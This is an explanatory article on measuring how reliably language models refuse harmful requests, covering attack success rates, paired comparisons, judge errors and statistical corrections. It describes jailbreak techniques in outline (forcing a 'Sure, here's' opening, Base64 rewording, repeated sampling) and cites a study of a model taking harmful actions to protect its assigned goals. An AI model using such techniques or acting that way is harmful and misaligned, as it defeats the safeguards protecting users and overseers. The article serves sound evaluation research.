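# Measuring how well language models refuse harmful requests: paired comparisons and attack success rates

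## What is being measured, and three ways to pair things

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or stalking a former partner, and safety evaluations check how reliably they do so. The result is usually the percentage of harmful requests, or of attempts at them, for which the model produced what it should have refused. In a different approach, a person judges which of two items is more harmful and repeats this for many other pairs. A statistical model then estimates each item's position on a scale from those judgments.

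Comparisons have worked well in other fields. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites 2017 work by Carlson and Montgomery, in which scores derived from annotators' comparisons captured qualities of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. This is a reason to try the method on refusals, but it doesn't show that the method works there.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

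A refusal is a response in which the model declines to provide what the prompt asks for. A jailbreak is an attempt to get it anyway. Many jailbreaks reword the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's" and of rewriting the request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. An attacker can also repeat the same request. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a request with a one in a hundred chance of success on each attempt will more likely than not succeed at least once in 70 attempts.

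Many responses fall between refusal and compliance. A model may open with a disclaimer and then supply the instructions, or agree and supply nothing useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, handles this by giving each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful conduct as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In nine of its eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts. A response that condemns a crime while explaining how to commit it therefore counts against the model.

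The judge is whatever makes such a decision, which may be a person, a few lines of code that search for phrases like "I'm sorry", or another language model. In the simplest case, the judge takes a prompt and a response and returns yes or no. The prompt matters as well as the response. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a test of the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On the same saved responses to one jailbreak, the classifier's share of yes verdicts shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it received the original request or the jailbreak's reworded version.

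The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Suppose an evaluator sends ten harmful prompts to a model, once each, and the judge decides that three of the responses contain what the model should have refused. The ASR is 30%. Now suppose the evaluator sends each prompt five times, and the judge marks 15 of the 50 responses as harmful, spread over six of the prompts. The ASR is still 30% per attempt, but it is 60% per prompt if one success in five attempts is enough. Both figures are called ASR, so comparing published results can be misleading.

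Those ten prompts stand in for all the requests of that kind that people might send. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such prompts to the patients in a drug trial, who stand in for everyone with the disease. On their account, an ASR estimates a probability that no one observes directly. The judge's verdict also stands in for an ideal verdict on what counts as harmful.

Measuring a prompt's harmfulness from paired comparisons takes a bolder inference than estimating a probability. A probability can be read naturally as a long-run frequency, but harmfulness has no such reading, so an evaluator has to infer it from its effects on judgments, as one infers temperature from the height of a column of mercury. What the resulting numbers mean depends on the kind of scale they form.

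### Order, distance and zero

The standard classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale gives only an order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Many harm ratings are ordinal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) had annotators use five grades from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", which may not be evenly spaced. People often average such ratings. Stevens did not want to ban this, but he pointed out that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

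On an interval scale, equal distances mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because zero Celsius does not mean an absence of temperature. Calendar dates also form an interval scale.

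A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Lengths, counts and durations are all on ratio scales. Ten years, for example, is twice as long as five years. Calendar years are not on a ratio scale, so it makes no sense to call the year 2026 twice the year 1013.

Percentages rank high in this classification because a probability has a real zero and a fixed unit. An ASR of 20% is exactly twice an ASR of 10%, whereas the positions that come out of paired comparisons form an interval scale at best. However, equal differences in percentages may not reflect equal differences in whatever produces them. Raising a model's refusal rate from 50% to 50.9% might take very little, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten of the remaining failures.

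Log-odds are the usual remedy. If p is the probability of refusal, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A refusal rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 50% has 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. On this scale, the move from 50% to 50.9% covers 0.04 units and the move from 99% to 99.9% covers 2.3. Log-odds have no upper limit, and a model that refused all ten prompts in the example would have infinite log-odds if its observed refusal rate were used as p. Log-odds form an interval scale only if equal steps in log-odds amount to equal steps in resistance to harmful requests, which is an assumption about models and prompts that may be false.

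### Three designs, and one that resembles them

"Pairwise evaluation" can refer to at least three set-ups, which collect different judgments and estimate different things. A common way of running ordinary ratings is easy to mistake for any of them.

| Design | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | What the results can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt comparison | Two prompts, no responses | Which prompt is more harmful | Prompt harmfulness (h) |
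| Response comparison | One prompt, two models' responses | Which response is more harmful | How harmful each model's responses are relative to the others' |
| Model-prompt contest | One prompt, one response | Whether the model refused | Model resistance (θ) and prompt difficulty (b) |
| Matched prompts (ratings only) | One prompt, one response | Whether, or how far, the response is harmful | Each model's ASR or average rating on the same prompts |

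In a prompt comparison, the judge sees two requests, without any model responses, and decides which would do more harm if someone fulfilled it. For example, one might ask for help picking a neighbour's lock and the other for help poisoning a reservoir. The harm a request would do if fulfilled is its prompt harmfulness, h.

Close pairs are harder to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives several criteria for calling one of two similar prompts more harmful, including a more vulnerable target, a demand for more graphic detail, and the absence of a protective purpose. For example, a question about self-injury counts as less harmful if the person asking wants "to understand the risks to avoid them". This last criterion fits h awkwardly because the information would be the same with or without the stated purpose, so a judge who rates the question as less harmful for that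 reason is partly judging the person asking.

A recent experiment used a similar design, but compared actions instead of prompts. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, which of two harmful actions was more severe. A single severity scale, running from short delays to 100 deaths, agreed with 98% of its choices. They then asked the same model whether it would carry out such an action to protect a goal. Severity, together with a similar scale for the goal's importance, explained over half of the variation in held-out test cases. So a severity scale can help predict behaviour, at least for the model that supplied the judgments, but it can't replace observing that behaviour.

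Response comparisons do concern behaviour. Two models receive the lock-picking prompt, and the judge decides whose response is worse. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, compared three small models this way on 984 prompts. They chose to measure relative harmfulness rather than an absolute rate. Pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt from 1 to 3, with 3 the most harmful, and could give a 0 to any response that was not harmful. StableLM came out as less harmful than Mistral or MPT.

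That 0 is a rating inside a ranking. It also let Atil and colleagues report that the three models produced harmful content 49%, 58% and 61% of the time, which they could not have determined from the ranks alone. A 1 marks the least harmful response in the set "1, 2, 3" and the most harmful one in the set "0, 0, 1".

Both responses also have to answer the same prompt. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick the more harmful of two models' outputs within a category such as fraud or weapons. But the models had generated their own scenarios, so one could win because its topic was more harmful. The win rates correlated only moderately, at 0.41, with scores from an automated rater. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each win rate in a category was based on ten outputs and three opponents.

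In the model-prompt contest, unlike the other two pairings, the judge scores each response separately. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) arranges these verdicts in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, and enters 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The analysis then treats each cell as a match between the model and the prompt, which the model wins by responding safely. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a safe response equal the model's resistance θ minus the prompt's difficulty b. A model whose θ equals a prompt's b responds safely half the time, and one whose θ is 2.2 higher does so nine times in ten.

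How hard a request is to refuse is a separate property from how harmful it is. In the results of Maple and colleagues, eight models gave violating responses to 3.65% of plain requests about indiscriminate weapons (7 responses out of 192) and 20.31% of plain requests for sexual content (39 out of 192), though few people would call the sexual content more dangerous. Under jailbreaks built from the same requests, the rates were 17.85% for weapons and 17.67% for sexual content. The jailbreaks made the weapons requests harder to refuse without changing the harm that fulfilling them would cause. The exact figures deserve little weight because each category had only 24 prompts and the automated judge was error-prone, but the increase for weapons is large.

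Unlike a plain percentage, the contest puts models that faced different prompts on a common scale, provided that the prompts overlap enough to link them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, rely on this property in an analysis of 192 models and eight sets of prompts. They had to discard every prompt on which all the models did the same thing, since such a prompt can't show how the models differ. This would also remove any prompt that every model answers harmfully, which a safety team would want to know about.

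The contest also spreads out models whose percentages bunch together near the top. On one set of 1,000 prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found 67 of 77 models above 95% safe. Two models, one at 95.7% (43 unsafe responses) and the other at 99.9% (one unsafe response), ended up almost five units apart. That distance is less informative if the judge got the second model's one unsafe response wrong.

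Matching prompts, which means giving every model the same ones, is good practice with ratings because it prevents a model from looking safer just because it got easier prompts. The judge still rates each response on its own. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, every model received every prompt, and annotators graded the 2,904 responses in each phase one at a time without knowing which model wrote them. The main collection in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), with 1,250 prompts and responses, did not match prompts across models, so it does not support a direct comparison between them. In a separate run for the same project, six models answered the same 600 prompts.

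The word "paired" can be confusing because its meaning varies. The "paired analysis" in that paper's subtitle compares the severity of each prompt with that of its response, while Maple and colleagues' "paired" evaluation sends each request with and without a jailbreak. Neither method has a judge choose between two items. However, a grid of verdicts on matched prompts can be used as data for model-prompt contests without further judging.

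### Which claims need which kind of number

Claims about how often something happens, such as "fewer than one in a thousand of these requests gets a harmful answer", need a percentage, and so does any release rule with a fixed ceiling. Maple and colleagues give their top grade only to models with a violation rate of at most 0.1%. Their four lower grades depend on the ratio between a model's rate and that of a reference model, and half the reference rate is enough for "Very Good". If the reference model failed 40% of the time, a model that failed 20% of the time would qualify. Response comparisons alone could not reveal that high failure rate, because the better response in every pair might still be dangerous.

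Some claims compare the sizes of differences. For example, an evaluator may want to say that the latest version of a model improved as much as the version before it did, or that a jailbreak adds as much difficulty to weapons requests as to fraud requests. Percentages can mislead here, especially near 0% and 100%, so a scale with meaningful distances is the right tool if the data support one. Evaluators still can't use such a scale to call something "twice as harmful", or multiply a position on it by a probability to get an expected harm, because its zero is arbitrary and moving it would change the answer.

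Evaluators often need only an order, such as which of two models to deploy first or which prompts a human reviewer should read first. Comparing responses can rank the models, and comparing prompts can rank the prompts. But if every model received the same prompts, ranking the models by a simple percentage may work just as well as fitting a scale. On all six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, the fitted positions put the models in nearly the same order as the raw safety scores, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher.

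## What a percentage success rate tells you, and when two can be compared

Attack success rates can be used to rank models only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Published rates often don't, even when they come from the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues trace the problem to choices evaluators make before they count anything: which harmful goals to test, what counts as success, and how to turn several attempts at one goal into one verdict. If two evaluators choose differently, their rates estimate different probabilities, and collecting more data won't make them comparable.

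### How many attempts

The clearest example is a paper that introduced a new jailbreak and tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model. It reported an ASR of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for an older one. For the new method, an automated scorer picked the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt and passed it to the judge. For the older method, the judge received a single response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two ASRs to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

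They then ran the same 100 prompts on Llama 2 themselves, collecting 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. At nearly all settings, about 20% of individual responses succeeded. But the share of prompts with at least one success rose as the randomness increased.

An evaluator can't convert an average success rate per response into a rate for repeated attempts without knowing how success varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that at one setting, two prompts in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate per response is 20%, and after 49 tries at each prompt, still only two of the ten have succeeded. At another setting, each of the ten prompts has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, so the rate per response is again 20%. But after 49 tries at each prompt, practically every one will have succeeded at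 least once.

Sending a harmful prompt many times without changing it can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, each jailbreak got about 50 attempts per prompt, while the unmodified prompts got one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts had an ASR of 0.31 and the best jailbreak had 0.88. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified prompts to the same model 50 times each, with very random sampling, the ASR was 0.83. That figure comes from a different judge, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

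*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at an ordinary level of randomness. When Llama 2 7B answered 50 unmodified harmful requests once each, none of the three judges counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, a language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. This also matters outside jailbreak comparisons, because a real user who gets a refusal can ask again.

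The number and arrangement of attempts can change which of two jailbreaks appears stronger. On Vicuna 7B, another small model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for another, when the first could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When each could generate up to five, the first had a success rate of 16% and the second 66%. The first jailbreak also went from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs and claim no statistical significance.

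### Which goals, and what counts as success

A high ASR may also mean that the prompts were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts from one benchmark's "Political Activities" category against the OpenAI policy that answering them supposedly broke. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. The benchmark paper had reported an ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

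Many researchers don't say what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whichever judge they used.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small models, with 50 requests per model. Under a judge that only searches for refusal phrases, one jailbreak succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) and ranked first. Under Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, the same jailbreak succeeded in 4 of 150 cases (2.7%) and ranked last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated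 the request. A search for refusal phrases counts such a response as a success because it contains none.

That judge is crude, but more careful judges also disagree, and not only because some are stricter than others. For another jailbreak, a trained classifier labeled none of 150 cases successful, while Qwen3-30B labeled 56 successful. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual responses, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from errors rather than from different definitions of success.

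Wan and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They took 2,080 saved responses from two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, under two attacks, and had eight automated judges assess all of them. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, following a written guideline. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of prompts for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no meaningful difference. HarmBench's classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, with rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%.

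The two judges made different kinds of errors. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful responses from Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that humans had labeled harmless. Nearly all were refusals, mostly to help with bombs or other weapons, and the tool apparently reacted to the mention of a bomb. The tool is given only the response, not the request.

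Even with a fixed judge, the ASR can depend on which scores count as successes. One of the eight judges scored each response from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Some comparisons are still useful despite these results. Six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and all eight gave the second attack a success rate at least 58 points higher than the first. Most disagreements between judges would not overturn a gap that large, but they could overturn a gap of two or three points. The human labels are also a weak standard, since they come from one person who could not check every factual claim in the responses.

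### How judge errors change the rate

The effect of judge errors follows from a short calculation. Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really are harmful under the chosen criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses make up a share α of the total and contribute TPR·α to the flagged share. Harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR·(1 − α). The expected ASR is therefore

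E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

The measured attack success rate (ASR) equals the true rate α for every value of α only if the judge makes no errors. Otherwise, false positives raise the ASR and missed harmful responses lower it, and α affects which effect is larger. Nearly all responses from very safe models are harmless, so false positives outnumber missed harmful responses and the models look less safe than they are.

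Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that two equally safe models can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of each model's responses are harmful, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The table shows the calculation for 100 responses per model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
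| Harmful responses flagged | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Observed ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The 14-point gap exists only because the judge flags model B's responses more readily, perhaps because of their style, but a reader would conclude that model A is safer. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each model, would not reveal this bias.

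Wan and colleagues published counts that include a real case. HarmBench's classifier detected 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses (a TPR of 77%) but only 10 of Llama 3's 26 (38%). Its FPR was about 1% on Llama 2 and zero on Llama 3. These rates are imprecise because there were so few harmful responses, but they account for all of Llama 3's apparent advantage.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, and a goal counts as a success if any of 50 attempts is flagged. The judge will then count 39.5% of goals as successes for a model that never produces anything harmful. This calculation comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who chose the 1% for illustration. In practice, a judge's errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but testing the judge only on single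 responses doesn't show how often it will wrongly count a goal as a success over 50 attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of safety judges against human labels discussed here. It covers 6,642 labelled responses from four models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. Four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

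These figures come only from responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on just 22% of them. This selection removed the plain refusals that make up most of a typical evaluation and that judges find easy. The researchers then balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful, which means a judge that flagged everything, as the fifth judge did, would score exactly 50%. The figures therefore show how well judges separate real successes from false alarms among responses that look harmful, not how often they are right in ordinary use. The judges did this poorly, and neither moving the threshold for a harmful verdict nor averaging several judges fixed the problem.

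False positives inflated some attacks' ASRs more than others'. In one example from the same work, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This adjustment removes false positives but can't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so in the notation above it leaves TPR·α, which is still below α.

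### Correcting for the judge

Rearranging the formula gives a fuller correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A in the table, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction's main condition, which is that TPR must exceed FPR. If they are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about α.

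To use the correction, an evaluator needs people to label some of the responses to estimate the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both those error rates and the ASR. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled responses are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. That example is easy because the judge's raw rate and its FPR are both 30%, so the corrected estimate is zero and the interval can extend only upward.

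Even a ten-point range is far too wide for a model that rarely fails. Suppose the ASR is 3%, the TPR is 90%, and the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 200 harmless responses, an FPR of 2%. The corrected rate is 1.1%. But with only 200 responses, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. The corrected rate would be 2.5% at the lower end and negative at the upper end. The correction is therefore least precise for the safest models. To confirm a very low rate, an evaluator may do better to have people read every flagged response and a sample of the others.

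Each model's correction must also use labelled responses from that model. On the pooled labels that Wan and colleagues collected for both Llama models, HarmBench's classifier has a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 0.6%. Correcting both models with these figures puts Llama 2 at 6.9% and Llama 3 at 2.4%. The uncorrected gap was 2.5 points in the wrong direction, and this correction widens it to 4.5 points.

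Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why this happens. When a correction uses the same judge error rates for both models, any mismatch between the judge's actual rates on the two is divided by TPR − FPR, so a weak judge magnifies it. On biology questions from a test of general knowledge, shared rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. One judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. These results are about whether answers were correct, not whether models refused, but the algebra is the same. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model before trusting a correction, which requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

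The correction can fail badly when the labelled responses differ from those in the test, as the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark shows. According to Maple and colleagues, its automated judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses in a human-labelled set and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. The benchmark's ASR across all models was 18.65%. The correction gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), an impossible rate of about −42%. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, so its error rates on the benchmark must have been different. The labelled set had 859 responses to attacks built from only 15 prompts, and it may have contained fewer plain refusals than the benchmark did.

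Some evaluators cut off corrected rates at 0% and 100%, as in *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. The cutoff is harmless when chance pushes an estimate slightly below zero, but it would turn the −42% into a reassuring 0%. *ScopeBench* sensibly treats the corrected rate as a secondary analysis, alongside the uncorrected one.

When a rule sets a fixed ceiling on the failure rate, an evaluator can adjust the ceiling instead of correcting the ASR. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces a ceiling of α with FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α. If the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%, a 1% ceiling becomes about 2.9%, which is the ASR expected from a model with a true failure rate of 1%. This adjustment uses the same information as correcting the ASR and has the same weaknesses.

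### Small percentages

Even with a perfect judge, the larger of two changes in percentage points can be the smaller in log-odds. A fall in ASR from 50% to 40% is ten points, and a fall from 2% to 1% is one point. In log-odds, the first fall is 0.41 and the second is 0.70.

How to rank the two falls depends on the purpose. Over 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test, the first fall prevents 1,000 harmful responses and the second prevents 100. Someone who cares about total harm should therefore compare the falls in percentage points, while someone who wants to know which safety measure changed its model more may prefer log-odds.

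The benchmark results of Maple and colleagues contain such a reversal. Under attack, the rate of violating responses rose from 8.85% to 20.45% for non-violent crimes and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation. The rise was larger for non-violent crimes in percentage points (11.6 against 9.6) but larger for child sexual exploitation in log-odds (1.15 against 0.97). The baseline rates rest on only 17 and 10 violating responses, so neither order is secure, but changing the units reverses the order. Maple and colleagues warn that a category with a high baseline has less room to get worse. The size of a gap between two ASRs also depends on how hard the prompts are to refuse.

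Using log-odds doesn't make up for having too little data. If one model fails on 2 prompts out of 100 and another fails on 1, the second looks twice as safe. But their Wilson intervals, a standard kind of confidence interval for proportions, overlap heavily, running from 0.6% to 7.0% for the first model and from 0.2% to 5.4% for the second. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for ASRs because they remain valid near 0% and 100%. When a model fails on 0 prompts out of 100, the simplest textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval extends to 3.7%.

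Such intervals assume that every response is an independent observation. Five responses to each of 1,000 prompts provide less information than one response to each of 5,000 prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, as *ScopeBench* does.

Judge errors also matter more when the success rate is low. If the judge labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the model that failed on 1 prompt out of 100 may never have produced a harmful response, and its true log-odds could be anywhere below the estimate. A scale built from the same verdicts would have the same problem.

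### What careful design can repair

Most of these problems come from how people collect and compare ASRs, and many can be fixed without abandoning the percentage. It is worth keeping because it has a direct meaning. If the test prompts resemble the requests a model will receive, and the judge is sound, an ASR of 2% means about 20 harmful responses per 1,000 such requests. Maple and colleagues acknowledge several of the criticisms above but keep ASR because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work.

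Maple and colleagues address several of these problems by sending the same 264 requests to each of eight models, both plainly and under attack, with the same settings and the same judge. Across all models, the share of violating responses rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks. The rate fell under attack in three of the eight models, and the researchers can't yet tell whether those models resisted the attacks, whether they failed to interpret the altered requests, or whether the judge failed to interpret the responses.

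The gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57. This is not evidence that models have become safer, because the earlier version used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. Results from later releases will also be hard to compare whenever the judge changes.

Using one judge under both conditions helps only if its error rates are the same in both. The difference between the expected ASRs is then (TPR − FPR) times the true difference, so it has the right sign but is too small. The FPR term common to both ASRs cancels in the subtraction but not in a ratio. With a judge whose TPR is 90% and FPR is 10%, two models with true rates of 5% and 2.5% have expected ASRs of 14% and 12%. The ratio of these ASRs is 0.86, although the second model fails half as often as the first. Most of the MLCommons grades depend on such a ratio to a reference model. Maple and colleagues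 intend this to offset part of the judge's error, but a shared FPR would pull every ratio towards 1 and hide real differences between models.

Jailbreaks should be compared using the same number of attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified requests that number too. They also recommend reporting how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, to distinguish a model that is merely unlikely to comply on any one attempt from one that keeps refusing over many. Even with equal numbers of attempts, the effort can differ, because some methods do a lot of extra computation before they produce a prompt.

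Many jailbreaks also have adjustable settings, and researchers often report only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one jailbreak in nine configurations against Mistral 7B, using 100 prompts. The best configuration had an ASR of 69%, the average was 39.7%, and 88% of the prompts succeeded in at least one configuration. Another jailbreak, tested in 36 configurations, had a best ASR of 81% and an average of 16%, and every prompt succeeded in at least one configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call the usual single figure incomplete, but not wrong.

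The average helps show how typical the headline result is, though it depends on which configurations the researchers include. The combined figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but extra attempts also raise it, both by giving the attack more chances to succeed and by creating more chances for false positives. Comparing it with the result of running the best configuration nine times would show how much the variety of configurations adds.

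When two models have answered the same prompts, an evaluator can use McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than a test that compares two separate percentages. It uses only the prompts on which one model gave a harmful response and the other did not. Suppose that among 600 prompts, 20 drew a harmful response only from model A and 5 only from model B. If the models were equally safe, each of these 25 harmful responses would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

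The public part of *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* applies this test to six models' responses to the same 600 prompts, some of them harmless. Six models make 15 pairs, so the researchers used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Grok-4 gave harmful responses to 20.2% of the prompts, significantly more than any other model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was next at 15.5%. On a second measure, how often a response was more severe than its prompt, the two models scored 9.7% and 7.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

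All of these verdicts came from GPT-5, which was also one of the six models. The researchers noticed that it had graded some accurate historical answers as violent. McNemar's test accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for a judge that grades one model's style more harshly than another's. Grok-4's lead is therefore well established in GPT-5's verdicts, but checking those verdicts against human labels for each model would show how much of the lead reflects Grok-4's behavior.

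## Collecting the comparisons: questions, pairs and judges

Paired comparisons depend on a judge as much as percentages do. An evaluator who collects comparisons has to decide what to ask, who will judge, which pairs to show, whether to accept ties, and which item to show first.

### The question

A judge asked only "Which is worse?" could pick the request that would do more harm if carried out, the one more likely to lead to harm, or the more offensive one, and different judges will use different criteria. For example, three requests might ask for instructions to grow a dangerous virus, help getting into an ex-partner's email, and a joke insulting an ethnic group. The virus instructions would do the most harm if someone followed them successfully. The email request is probably the most likely to lead to harm, because almost anyone could follow the advice, while few people could grow a virus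 even with instructions. Many people would find the joke the most offensive.

To measure prompt harmfulness (h), the question has to specify that someone fulfils both requests. One version would be: "Suppose someone got full answers to both requests and acted on them. Which would cause more harm?"

Questions about responses can also mix several qualities. In *Two to Tango* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models safely, the judge has to prefer the response that is "safer and still appropriately helpful". That criterion makes sense for choosing between models to deploy, but when both models refuse a harmful request, the judge may pick the refusal with the better advice. A scale meant to measure harm then partly measures helpfulness.

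*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of harmfulness judges, uses a narrower definition, under which a response is harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request, and would help achieve the request's goal. Disclaimers elsewhere in the response make no difference. For a comparison, this suggests asking which response would give more practical help to someone pursuing the harmful goal.

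Small changes in wording can affect the verdict too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models two equivalent versions of "Which response is better?", 20 times each for ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair. The answers in each pair were close in quality, and verdicts on clear-cut pairs would probably change less often. Still, it is worth settling on the wording before collecting any data and trying a second wording on a sample.

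### The judge

People can be inconsistent when they rate harm, so the choice of annotators affects the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

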